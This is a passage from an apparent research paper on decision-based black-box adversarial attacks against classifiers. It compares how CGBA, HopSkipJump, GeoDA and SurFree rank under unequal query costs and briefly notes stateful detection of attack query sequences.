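CGBA ranks first at all four values of $c^{*}$. HopSkipJump outperforms GeoDA when $c^{*}$ is 2 or 5 but falls behind it at 100 and 1,000. SurFree outperforms HopSkipJump only at 1,000. Most of this reordering probably comes from the number of queries shrinking as $c^{*}$ rises, because GeoDA also outperforms HopSkipJump at small budgets and falls behind at larger ones when all queries count equally. Unequal query weights affect the ranking of two attacks independently of this only if the attacks send different shares of their queries into the original class.

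The simplest way to handle this is to report $N_{\text{source}}$ and $N_{\text{other}}$ separately, so that readers can apply the weights that fit their own system. The formula still has only two weights, and Salmani and colleagues suggest that each class could have its own, or that the weight could depend on the classifier's confidence. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes keeping a history of queries and looking for a series that seems to be building an adversarial example. An attack on a service that does this may also have to avoid detection, and a raw query count doesn't measure how hard that is.
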